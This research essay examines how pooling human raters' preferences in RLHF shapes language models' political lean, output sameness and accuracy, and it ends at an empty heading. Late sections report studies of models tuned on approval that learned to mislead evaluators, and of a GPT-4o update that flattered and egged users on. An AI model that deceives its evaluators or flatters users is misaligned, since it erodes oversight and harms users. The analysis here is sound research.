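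These experiments used small, artificial sets of preferences, and the color experiment had no axes for measuring distance from a yolk. Shi and colleagues' results on Nash learning are mathematical, and the experiments that located the uncovered set on a plane used committees of people. Testing the distance bounds on a language model would require raters with known ideal points on at least two axes, such as length and technical level, and enough ratings of each pair to establish what the majority prefers.

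## Do trained models hold the middle opinion of their raters?

Studies often find that tuned language models answer political questions to the left of the public's median. Training could still lead to the median rater's favorite response, because a company's raters may differ from the public. The lean could also come from the base model or from the rules companies write about political answers. No published study appears to have compared a tuned model with the median of its own raters while ruling out these other influences.

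### What a fair test would compare

Suppose a survey asks whether cities should limit rent increases, with five answers from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor". The public's median answer is "neither", while the median among one company's raters is "somewhat favor". A tuned model that answers "somewhat favor" matches its raters' median but not the public's. If the base model already gave that answer, tuning may have contributed nothing. A fair test therefore compares the tuned model's answer with both the base model's and the median rater's.

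A test also has to separate the effect of the raters' choices from the effects of everything else a company does, such as fine-tuning on example answers or training on written principles. The simplest way is to tune two copies of the same base model identically, except that each learns from a different group of raters' comparisons.

Survey answers are only a rough guide to what raters want from a chatbot. Someone who strongly favors rent control may still prefer a response that gives the arguments on both sides. The relevant median is the median of raters' preferred responses, which could be more neutral than the median of their views.

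### Survey answers before and after tuning

The best-known early study is by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls and recorded the probability of each answer. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of Americans overall and of 60 demographic groups. A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical. The score falls as more probability has to move, or move farther along the ordered answers, to turn one into the other.

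The table gives some of the scores for davinci, an OpenAI base model, and text-davinci-003, a later model tuned with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

After tuning, the group that best matched the model shifted from moderates to liberals and from poorer people to richer ones. All the scores also fell, but this is weak evidence against the median account, because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and no such model can match a divided public. If people split evenly among four ordered answers, a model that always gives one of the two middle answers scores only 0.67, even though both are medians.

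If a model always gives the same answer, the score depends on the average distance between that answer and the respondents' answers. The median minimizes this distance, so a higher score suggests that the model is closer to a group's median. But groups whose members agree with each other also score higher, and the gap between liberals and moderates is small.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the raters OpenAI had described for InstructGPT, an earlier project. Those raters were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. This fits the idea that models follow their raters, but the researchers warn that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated responses for its commercial models. A shortage of older raters also can't fully explain the tuned models' poor match with people over 65, because the base models matched them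 poorly too. AI21 Labs' tuned model matched much the same groups as its base models, so tuning doesn't always cause a shift.

Later studies differ on how much of the lean comes from tuning. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarizes work in which base models were often fairly neutral and tuned models leaned left on economic and cultural questions. But when *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base and tuned models on seven policy questions, tuning had a small or moderate effect on most of them. On some questions it reversed the lean, as it did for two Llama models on stay-at-home parenting.

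This is difficult partly because base models often don't answer survey questions. In the same study, the base versions of Llama and OLMo gave no yes-or-no answers when asked directly. A base model can therefore look neutral because the test didn't reveal its lean.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined training datasets for open models and found that all of them leaned left. The stances in the text correlated strongly with the models' answers, and this was already true of most base models. Some of the lean that researchers find after tuning may therefore come from internet text rather than from raters.

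### Current models and the public's median

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans judge anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 evaluations, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw the most slant in OpenAI's models and the least in Google's. Stanford GSB, where Hall works, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

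This is good evidence that the models' answers were left of what most Americans consider neutral. It is weaker evidence about training, because the participants weren't the models' raters. A short instruction to be neutral also reduced the perceived slant considerably, so a trained model's position can change with its instructions.

A model's measured political position also depends on the type of question. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections. All of them landed left of the center of parliament. He then gave eight leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Most of the eight agreed most closely with parties of the center and center-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

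Referendums are a useful test because the median voter is on the winning side when there are only two options. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48 votes, including 12 of the 13 closest. Grok chose it in only 29, mainly because it voted no on all but three proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

GPT-5.4 may have seen the vote results in its training text, which would weaken the strong support its record seems to give a median account. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release. Two models had at least eight such votes. Their agreement with the winning side fell from 80% to 75% for one and from 75% to 63% for the other, differences well within chance for so few votes. This is evidence against memory as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule that explanation out for GPT-5.4. Even without memory, a match with the median Swiss voter would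 not show that pooling raters produced it, because Swiss voters probably make up a tiny share of OpenAI's raters.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured which responses people want from a chatbot, which surveys of political views don't measure. It used nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, participants chose among several responses, including a balanced one and two that expressed opposite values. The values varied along two axes, from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression.

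In every country, people's average choices formed a single cluster around "balanced", though many people were far from it in each direction. The English responses of all 21 models were almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side of both axes, where only 41% of people's scores fell. The models were clearly away from the public's middle on these two axes.

A deployed chatbot's position may vary with the user. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same questions just before the November 2026 midterms, with its memory of past conversations on and off. Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The shift is small, but a test on a fresh account can miss it.

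### Raters, candidates and base models

If a model's opinions differ from the public's median, its raters' opinions may too. In several experiments, changing the raters changed the model, at least modestly.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) came close to a fair test in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM, a public dataset that records each rater's background. One copy was trained on comparisons from all 1,394 raters. A second was trained only on those from a panel of 145, drawn by lottery to match US adults on traits such as age, education and religion. A third was trained on everyone's comparisons, with more weight on raters who were more likely to be selected for the panel. An AI judge ranked the copies' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up in an earlier project.

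The panel's model beat the all-rater model 62% of the time, and the weighted model beat it 52% of the time. The second comparison is cleaner because the weighted and all-rater models learned from the same pairs, but the effect was small. The panel's model learned from only a tenth as many distinct pairs, and just 56 of the panel's 145 members were from the United States. Sana and colleagues' results suggest that representative raters move a model toward the public's stated principles, but they don't show whether any of the models reached its own raters' median.

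Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained separate models on different groups' ratings of responses to gender-related prompts. Training on liberals' ratings improved emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than training on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings reduced toxicity by 3.4 points more than training on men's. Raters within each group often disagreed, so each model reflected a mixture of views. These results can't show whether training selects the median rater's favorite or the mean rater's, because either would respond to a change of group.

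Overall averages may hide the effect of changing raters. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators judged the same items. The groups chose different winners for 29.8% of the items, but their judgments ranked six models in the same order. Each group had only two annotators per item, so chance probably accounts for many of the differences. Even so, a fair test should compare a model with its raters prompt by prompt.

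Even representative raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that when models produced four candidate responses in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasized security. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. With these more varied sets, the usual training methods became better at learning preferences in every direction. A model could therefore end up away from its raters' median because few of the candidate responses were on the other side of it.

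The base model also affects what the reward model learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom".

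Christian and colleagues then trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The Llama versions scored words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma versions scored words about relationships higher. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped. About 100,000 comparisons mostly removed it, but a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many.

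When the same raters' choices produce two different favorites, at most one can be the median rater's. Preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, and the base model's tendencies have more influence where raters' choices give little guidance. Such differences may therefore be smaller for ordinary requests.

That could help explain a result in *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which compared seven open reward models with US survey respondents. The groups that matched best included people from the South with less formal education, and people with extreme political views were among the worst matches. This is closer to what Santurkar and colleagues found in base models than to what they found in OpenAI's tuned models.

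The reward models' overall match with a second group of respondents, from PRISM, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. These figures are hard to interpret because Elle converted rewards into probabilities with an exponential formula, so doubling every reward would change the match without changing which answer scored highest. The order of the groups was more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.67 between reward models.

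### Written policies and developers' choices

Even a complete record of a company's raters might not explain its model's political answers. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) describes an Anthropic model trained to be helpful using comparisons from raters who were mostly North American and roughly matched the US Census. For honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic used written principles, some based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others encouraging perspectives from outside the United States. If the model's answers differed from the median American's, these principles could be the reason.

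Some model behavior looks more like the result of a company rule than of pooled rater preferences. In the midterm study, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Raters may like that restraint, but a company could also require it regardless of what raters prefer. Hall argues in the Free Systems essay *AI's Political Architecture* that, until better tools exist, technology executives are effectively left to decide their models' ideological direction.

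Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found signs of developers' influence by comparing the base and tuned versions of seven small open models. They described disputes between two countries to each model and asked which country had acted more justifiably. After tuning, six of the seven models shifted in the direction Bladon and Bent associated with the developer's home country or region, toward China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. Qwen changed most, going from close to neutral to favoring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

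With seven models, six shifts in the expected direction could easily be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also used the size of the shifts gave p = 0.03. Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly favoring China. The title attributes the shifts to "the humans", but the experiment doesn't separate the influence of raters from that of executives. Qwen's shift could have come from Chinese raters who preferred pro-China answers, a company policy, or a set of example answers.

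### When raters split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied pooling more directly by looking at pairs of responses on which raters disagreed, using two datasets that kept every rater's judgment. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, raters took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request, which suggests differences of taste more than mistakes.

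They trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair of responses and others on every rater's choice, then tested them on new pairs. For the dataset with four raters per pair, the table shows the average probability that Bradley-Terry models gave to the response they scored higher.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every choice |
|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
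| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% |

When raters took opposite sides, the reward models scored one response higher by about as much as when raters agreed. This happened whether the models were trained on majority labels or on every rater's choice. It is unsurprising for majority labels, which record a narrow win the same way as a unanimous one. Training on every choice should in theory give equal scores to two responses that split raters evenly. But these reward models had to judge unfamiliar pairs, and a single score can reflect a general preference for detail without showing that raters would disagree about how much a particular answer needs.

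A trained model can clearly favor one side and still fit the median account because, as in a referendum, the majority's choice is also the median rater's. But the reward model may score the minority's side higher, and an even split has no majority. Tuning can then magnify a small difference in scores, as with the heat-pump responses. At β = 5, a predicted preference of 58% becomes odds of about five to one if the base model is equally likely to give either response.

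### The missing comparison

Studies so far have compared models' opinions with those of the general public. Tuned models tend to be left of the American median on political questions and more secular and self-expressive than people in several countries. On concrete Swiss proposals, though, most were close to the center. Raters, candidate pools, base models and instructions can all change a model's position. None of this measures how far a model is from its own raters' median.

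A direct test could begin with the prompts in *Community Alignment* that at least ten people rated. Researchers could place the responses on an axis such as length or traditional versus secular values, and estimate each rater's ideal point from their choices. They could then tune several base models on the comparisons, with no written principles, and measure where the models' answers fell on the axis before and after tuning. Prompts with lopsided preferences would be the most informative because the median and mean ideal points are far apart. Ten raters give only a rough estimate of a median, so the researchers would need to combine results from many prompts. AI companies could run a larger version with their own data if they recorded which rater made each choice.

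## Is sameness in model output caused by averaging raters?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a chatbot for a joke about cars five times and got the same joke each time. People often attribute such repetition to pooling raters' preferences. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, describe how a single reward model blends conflicting views, and how tuning then amplifies the majority's view and makes responses less diverse.

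Blandness and repetition are separate problems, though. A bland response is one that few people dislike and few love. A repetitive model gives nearly the same response every time, which could be bland or very odd. At least three things could contribute to these problems:

- **Compromise.** Raters want different things, and the top-scoring response falls somewhere between them.
- **Familiarity.** Each rater slightly prefers text that resembles what they have read before.
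- **Amplification.** Tuning turns a small lead in score into near-certainty.

Of these explanations, only compromise requires raters to disagree. If compromise were the main cause, a model trained on one person's choices would be less bland than one trained on a pool of raters. Familiarity would make the single-rater model just as conventional as the pooled one, and amplification would make it just as repetitive.

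Pooling raters' preferences affects which response scores highest, but it doesn't explain why a model would give that response every time. When raters disagree, pooling brings the scores closer together. If one rater picks response A over response B 95% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is 2.9. If a pool of raters splits evenly, the gap is zero, and tuning leaves the ratio of A to B the same as in the base model.

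Pooling could still make different companies' models resemble each other, because large random samples of the same population have nearly the same average preferences even when individuals have opposite tastes. If each company trained its model on a different person's choices, the models would probably differ more than they do now.

### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

How much tuning amplifies a lead depends on β, which is larger when the penalty for drifting from the base model is weaker:

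tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B and the base model produces each equally often. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between A and B is ln(55/45), or about 0.20, so the tuned model produces A and B in a ratio of (55/45) to the power β.

| β | How often the tuned model gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 20, the response that 45% of raters preferred has almost disappeared. This can happen even when neither response is a compromise, such as when they are two very different jokes, each with devoted fans. The number of raters doesn't matter, since one person who picked A 55% of the time would produce the same table.

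In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where tuning virtually eliminates minority preferences. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents raters' choices perfectly, so a better reward model would not be enough to prevent it.

They also show that tuning can amplify the base model's tendencies instead of the majority's preference. In general, the tuned model matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the base model gives both responses equally often. If the base model gives B nine times as often as A, the tuned model at β = 1 gives A only 12% of the time, although most raters prefer A. A doesn't become the more common response until β reaches about 11.

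To measure how strongly base models favor some responses over others, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models. In many pairs, the base model was overwhelmingly more likely to give one response, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. They suggest that length may be responsible, because a text's probability generally shrinks with every added word. That makes the result hard to interpret. A particular 600-word explanation of a heat pump is far less likely than a particular 80-word one, but there are vastly more possible 600-word explanations, so the model may still write long ones often.

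Amplification can also occur without raters. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the pressure toward a single outcome comes from maximizing average reward, and that the penalty opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark each answer as valid or invalid. It predicts that if the model can't represent the ideal mix of valid answers, a weak penalty will push it toward fewer and fewer of them.

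### A shared liking for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same tendency, which they call typicality bias, in HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by the average log probability that a base model assigned to its words.

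The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Being one standard deviation more typical multiplied a response's odds of winning by 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. A response with an otherwise even chance would win about 59% of the time. The effect remained when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

In four other datasets, base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the researchers couldn't control for correctness, and better responses may also be more typical. But GPT-4 made all the judgments in one of these datasets, so disagreement among people can't directly explain the pattern there.

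Even the HelpSteer result may partly reflect a preference for clarity rather than bias, since the clearer of two equally correct responses may also use more typical wording. The estimate is an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether nearly every rater favors familiar text or only some do.

To show how this preference could reduce variety, Zhang and colleagues model the reward as a response's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its base probability. Substituting this into the formula for the tuned model gives

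tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × quality)

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which makes common responses more common. For example, suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model produces them 60% and 40% of the time. With an exponent of 5, the tuned model produces the more common joke 88% of the time.

The researchers' estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on average probability per word or word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. The odds are easier to apply. If the reward model learns the bias exactly, tuning multiplies the more typical response's odds by 1.42 at β = 1 and by 1.42¹⁰, about 33, at β = 10. This compounds the base model's own tendency to give that response more often. A mild preference for the familiar could therefore make a model very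 repetitive, but only if tuning amplifies it strongly.

### How similar are different models' responses?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They used another model to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

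Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures overstate the problem, because responses to the same request naturally share a topic and format. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the excess is specific to AI.

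The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of responses and a weaver in 13.6%. Responses about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

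Amplification alone can't explain why so many companies' models produced the river metaphor. If several metaphors had nearly equal scores, small random differences in each company's data should have led the models to favor different ones. Similar pools of raters could have pushed the models toward the same metaphor, but so could similar training text, since base models learn from much of the same internet. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and text generated by other models as possible explanations, but leave the cause open. The river metaphor fits the familiarity account well because it is a cliché, but few raters would object to it, so it doesn't rule out compromise.

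Errors in reward models may add to the sameness. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each response or pair of responses in a smaller set. The judges often disagreed, and reward models matched their average ratings less well when the responses were similar in quality. If two responses deserve nearly the same score, a small error can decide which one scores higher, and tuning can then make the model repeat that one even though raters don't particularly favor it.

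Evidence from the Community Alignment project counts against a simple version of the compromise account. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that models' English responses were more secular and self-expressive than the responses people typically chose. A compromise among those people would have been closer to the middle of their views. But they weren't the models' raters, who could have a different middle. The lean was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi.

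People's scores also varied much more than the models' did. Part of that difference is probably due to chance, because each person's position on the two axes depended on only about 14 choices. A score near the middle can also hide strong preferences, since someone who chose a traditional response to one request and a secular one to another would land there.

The project's results on candidate responses suggest that some sameness begins before anyone rates the responses. Sampling more randomly from a model didn't consistently produce a wider range of values. Even with candidates from 21 different models, the tuned models learned less about people's differing values than they did with candidates from one model prompted for diverse responses.

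### Where training loses variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured output variety after each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open models. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The "Think" version learns to reason before answering, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table shows how each stage changed variety, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

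| Training stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from preference pairs | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

In both versions, the largest loss of variety came when the model learned to imitate examples, a stage that involves no comparisons. Two other AI models had written all the examples for Think. Instruct started from the Think model as it stood after this stage, then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the lost variety.

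Disagreement among human raters also probably doesn't explain the losses in the preference stage, because the pairs came partly from a method that matches a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, and partly from GPT judges. Raters could still have influenced the results indirectly, since the models that wrote the examples and judged the pairs had probably been tuned on human preferences.

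A third version went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the base model's variety. This shows that optimizing a reward doesn't always cause a large loss, but the rewards were mostly for tasks such as math and code. On story prompts, this version kept nearly all its variety and was no better than the base model. The loss could be large where a reward did apply. On grade-school math problems, where no raters checked the answers, reinforcement learning in the Instruct version removed 37% of the base model's variety by concentrating on the most common correct method.

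Losing variety is not always harmful, because some of the lost variety is wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, the loss was 38% as large as it was across all answers on one set of programming problems, and 83% as large on a test of following precise instructions. An AI judge also preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the final models' stories were much more alike.

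Other models lose variety at different stages. Zhang and colleagues found that the diversity score for poems from Tulu 3, another open model, fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after the model imitated examples, then to 10.8% after it learned from preference pairs. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they are supposed to match, so a loss isn't inevitable.

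*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This kind of sameness comes from copying examples and doesn't require compromise among raters, a taste for the familiar or a reward.

Models can be repetitive even when there is almost nothing for raters to disagree about. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should give every option equally often. Models tuned to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

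Together, these experiments support narrow training examples and amplification as causes of repetition. Familiarity plausibly explains why models repeat conventional responses in particular, though the evidence that it affects tuned models is less direct. Compromise among raters may make responses blander, as the theory of Borda scores suggests, but these experiments give little reason to think it makes models repeat themselves.

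### Testing one rater against a pool

Researchers could test whether averaging raters causes sameness by changing only who supplies the comparisons. One person could judge 10,000 pairs of varied responses, and a pool of 100 people could judge the same pairs, with each person taking 100 of them. The researchers would then tune a copy of the same base model on each set of labels. They would need to repeat the single-rater part with several people, since one person's taste might be unusual or bland.

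| Cause | Expected result for the single-rater models |
|---|---|
| Compromise | Less bland than the pooled model, and different from each other |
| Familiarity | As conventional as the pooled model, and similar to each other |
| Amplification | At least as repetitive as the pooled model, and less so at a lower β |

The comparison would be misleading if the researchers used the same β for every model. One person's choices are usually more consistent than a group's, so the single-rater reward models would have larger gaps between scores, and tuning would amplify them more. The single-rater models could then be more repetitive even if pooling reduced variety in other ways. Adjusting β until every tuned model had moved equally far from the base model would make the comparison fairer.

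A second pool of 100 people with similar tastes would show whether disagreement among raters matters or only their number. If this pool's model were as bland as the mixed pool's, compromise would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers should also measure blandness separately from repetition, by asking new raters how many responses they love and how many they dislike. At a minute per comparison, each single rater would need about 170 hours, so a first version might use AI judges with assigned tastes. But those judges may share a liking for familiar text, so human raters would still be needed to measure how much of the sameness comes from people.

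## Does pooling hold accuracy down to the typical rater's level?

Many requests have a right answer, or at least a standard that most people would accept on reflection. For example, an explanation of a heat pump should describe the refrigerant cycle correctly, whatever length the reader prefers. When raters disagree because some of them are mistaken, pooling their choices can produce a model that is more accurate than any one of them or less accurate than the typical rater, depending largely on whether they make the same mistakes.

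### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that vote on a question with one right and one wrong answer. His jury theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right and that their mistakes are independent. If that chance is above 50%, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%, or zero if each voter's chance is below 50%.

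If three raters are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises further above the individual rate in larger groups.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

Real raters' mistakes are rarely independent, because the same features of a response mislead many people. Suppose raters are still right 60% of the time on average, but some questions are harder than others. On four-fifths of the questions, each rater is right 70% of the time. On the rest, a fluent wrong answer fools most people, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. A majority of 101 raters then gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the deceptive ones wrong, for an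 accuracy of 80%. Adding another thousand raters would not raise it. On the deceptive questions, pooling lowers accuracy from 20% to nearly zero.

### Right about the order, wrong about the labels

When companies pay for only one judgment per pair, their reward models pool judgments across pairs. For example, 10,000 raters might each judge a different pair in which one response contains an arithmetic mistake and the other doesn't. If 60% of them choose the correct response, about 4,000 of the labels are wrong. But if the reward model can recognize arithmetic mistakes, it fits the labels best by scoring responses with a mistake about 0.41, or ln(60/40), lower than responses without one. With this many labels, chance moves the observed share by only about half a percentage point, so 60% is easy to distinguish from an even split.

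This reward model ranks every pair correctly, yet it agrees with only 60% of the labels. No model could do better on new labels, because the other 40% are random rater errors. A reward model can therefore rank responses very well despite low agreement with individual raters. But if raters reliably prefer fluent but wrong responses to correct ones, a reward model that learns this preference will agree with their labels more often and rank the responses worse.

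Tuning then widens the lead. If the base model gives the correct and incorrect responses equally often, the tuned model gives the correct one 98% of the time at β = 10. The sharpening that makes a model repeat one joke can also make it almost always right. When only 45% of raters choose the correct response, sharpening lowers accuracy instead, and the tuned model is right 12% of the time at the same β.

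### Differences that raters can't see

If no rater can detect an error, raters choose the correct response as often as the flawed one, unless style influences their choices. Tuning on an even split doesn't change the model, so the tuned model makes these errors as often as the base model.

A few knowledgeable raters can change that. If 10% of raters always spot the error and the other 90% guess, the correct response wins 55% of comparisons. Around 400 labels are enough to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence, and across a large dataset the reward model can learn something the median rater doesn't know. But if the other 90% choose the flawed response more than about 56% of the time, perhaps because it sounds more confident, the flawed response wins most comparisons.

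One widely cited experiment appeared to show models exploiting raters' failure to spot errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tuned one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the output was correct, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. In all three settings, people approved more of the output after tuning, but its correctness barely changed.

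| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before tuning | Wrong outputs accepted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setting, the evaluators' accuracy fell from 57% to 42%, below the 50% threshold in Condorcet's theorem. If all the questions were equally hard and the evaluators' errors were independent, a majority vote of 101 evaluators would go from being right 93% of the time to 4%.

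However, the training had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never received the story. The model that answered the questions received only its beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When they reproduced the original training, the tuned model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model could still learn which arguments sounded good, though it had no way to learn which answer was right.

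They then reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1, letting it reason first and giving both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy was close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is good evidence of what can happen when the judge lacks the relevant facts, but much weaker evidence about a company that gives its raters and reward models what they need to check an answer.

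### Biases that raters share

The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI later withdrew, involved a bias shared by many users. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI, before release the usual evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had to decide whether to release the update despite the testers' concerns. It did, and later said that was the wrong decision.

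A larger trial would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. Users with different opinions may have approved contradictory responses, but most of them favored responses that agreed with them. This may partly be taste, since some people want a warmer chatbot. Taste is a weaker defense when a chatbot encourages an impulsive decision, because the user who gave it a thumbs-up may regret the decision a week later.

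OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and committing to block a release over problems with a model's behavior even when users' ratings are good, which lets a few careful judges overrule the pool. The episode is less informative about paid raters because, as Chandna and colleagues stress, training on users' feedback differs from training on the judgments of people hired to compare responses.

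Paid raters have their own problems, including inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure was 36%. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems as 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

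In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters judged content less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Pooling would remove most of the effect of swings in individual raters' judgments if they were random, but adding more raters of the same kind would reproduce this lean. The lean could be partly an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A rater can also be consistent but wrong, by reliably applying a mistaken standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

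### Models that outplay their teachers

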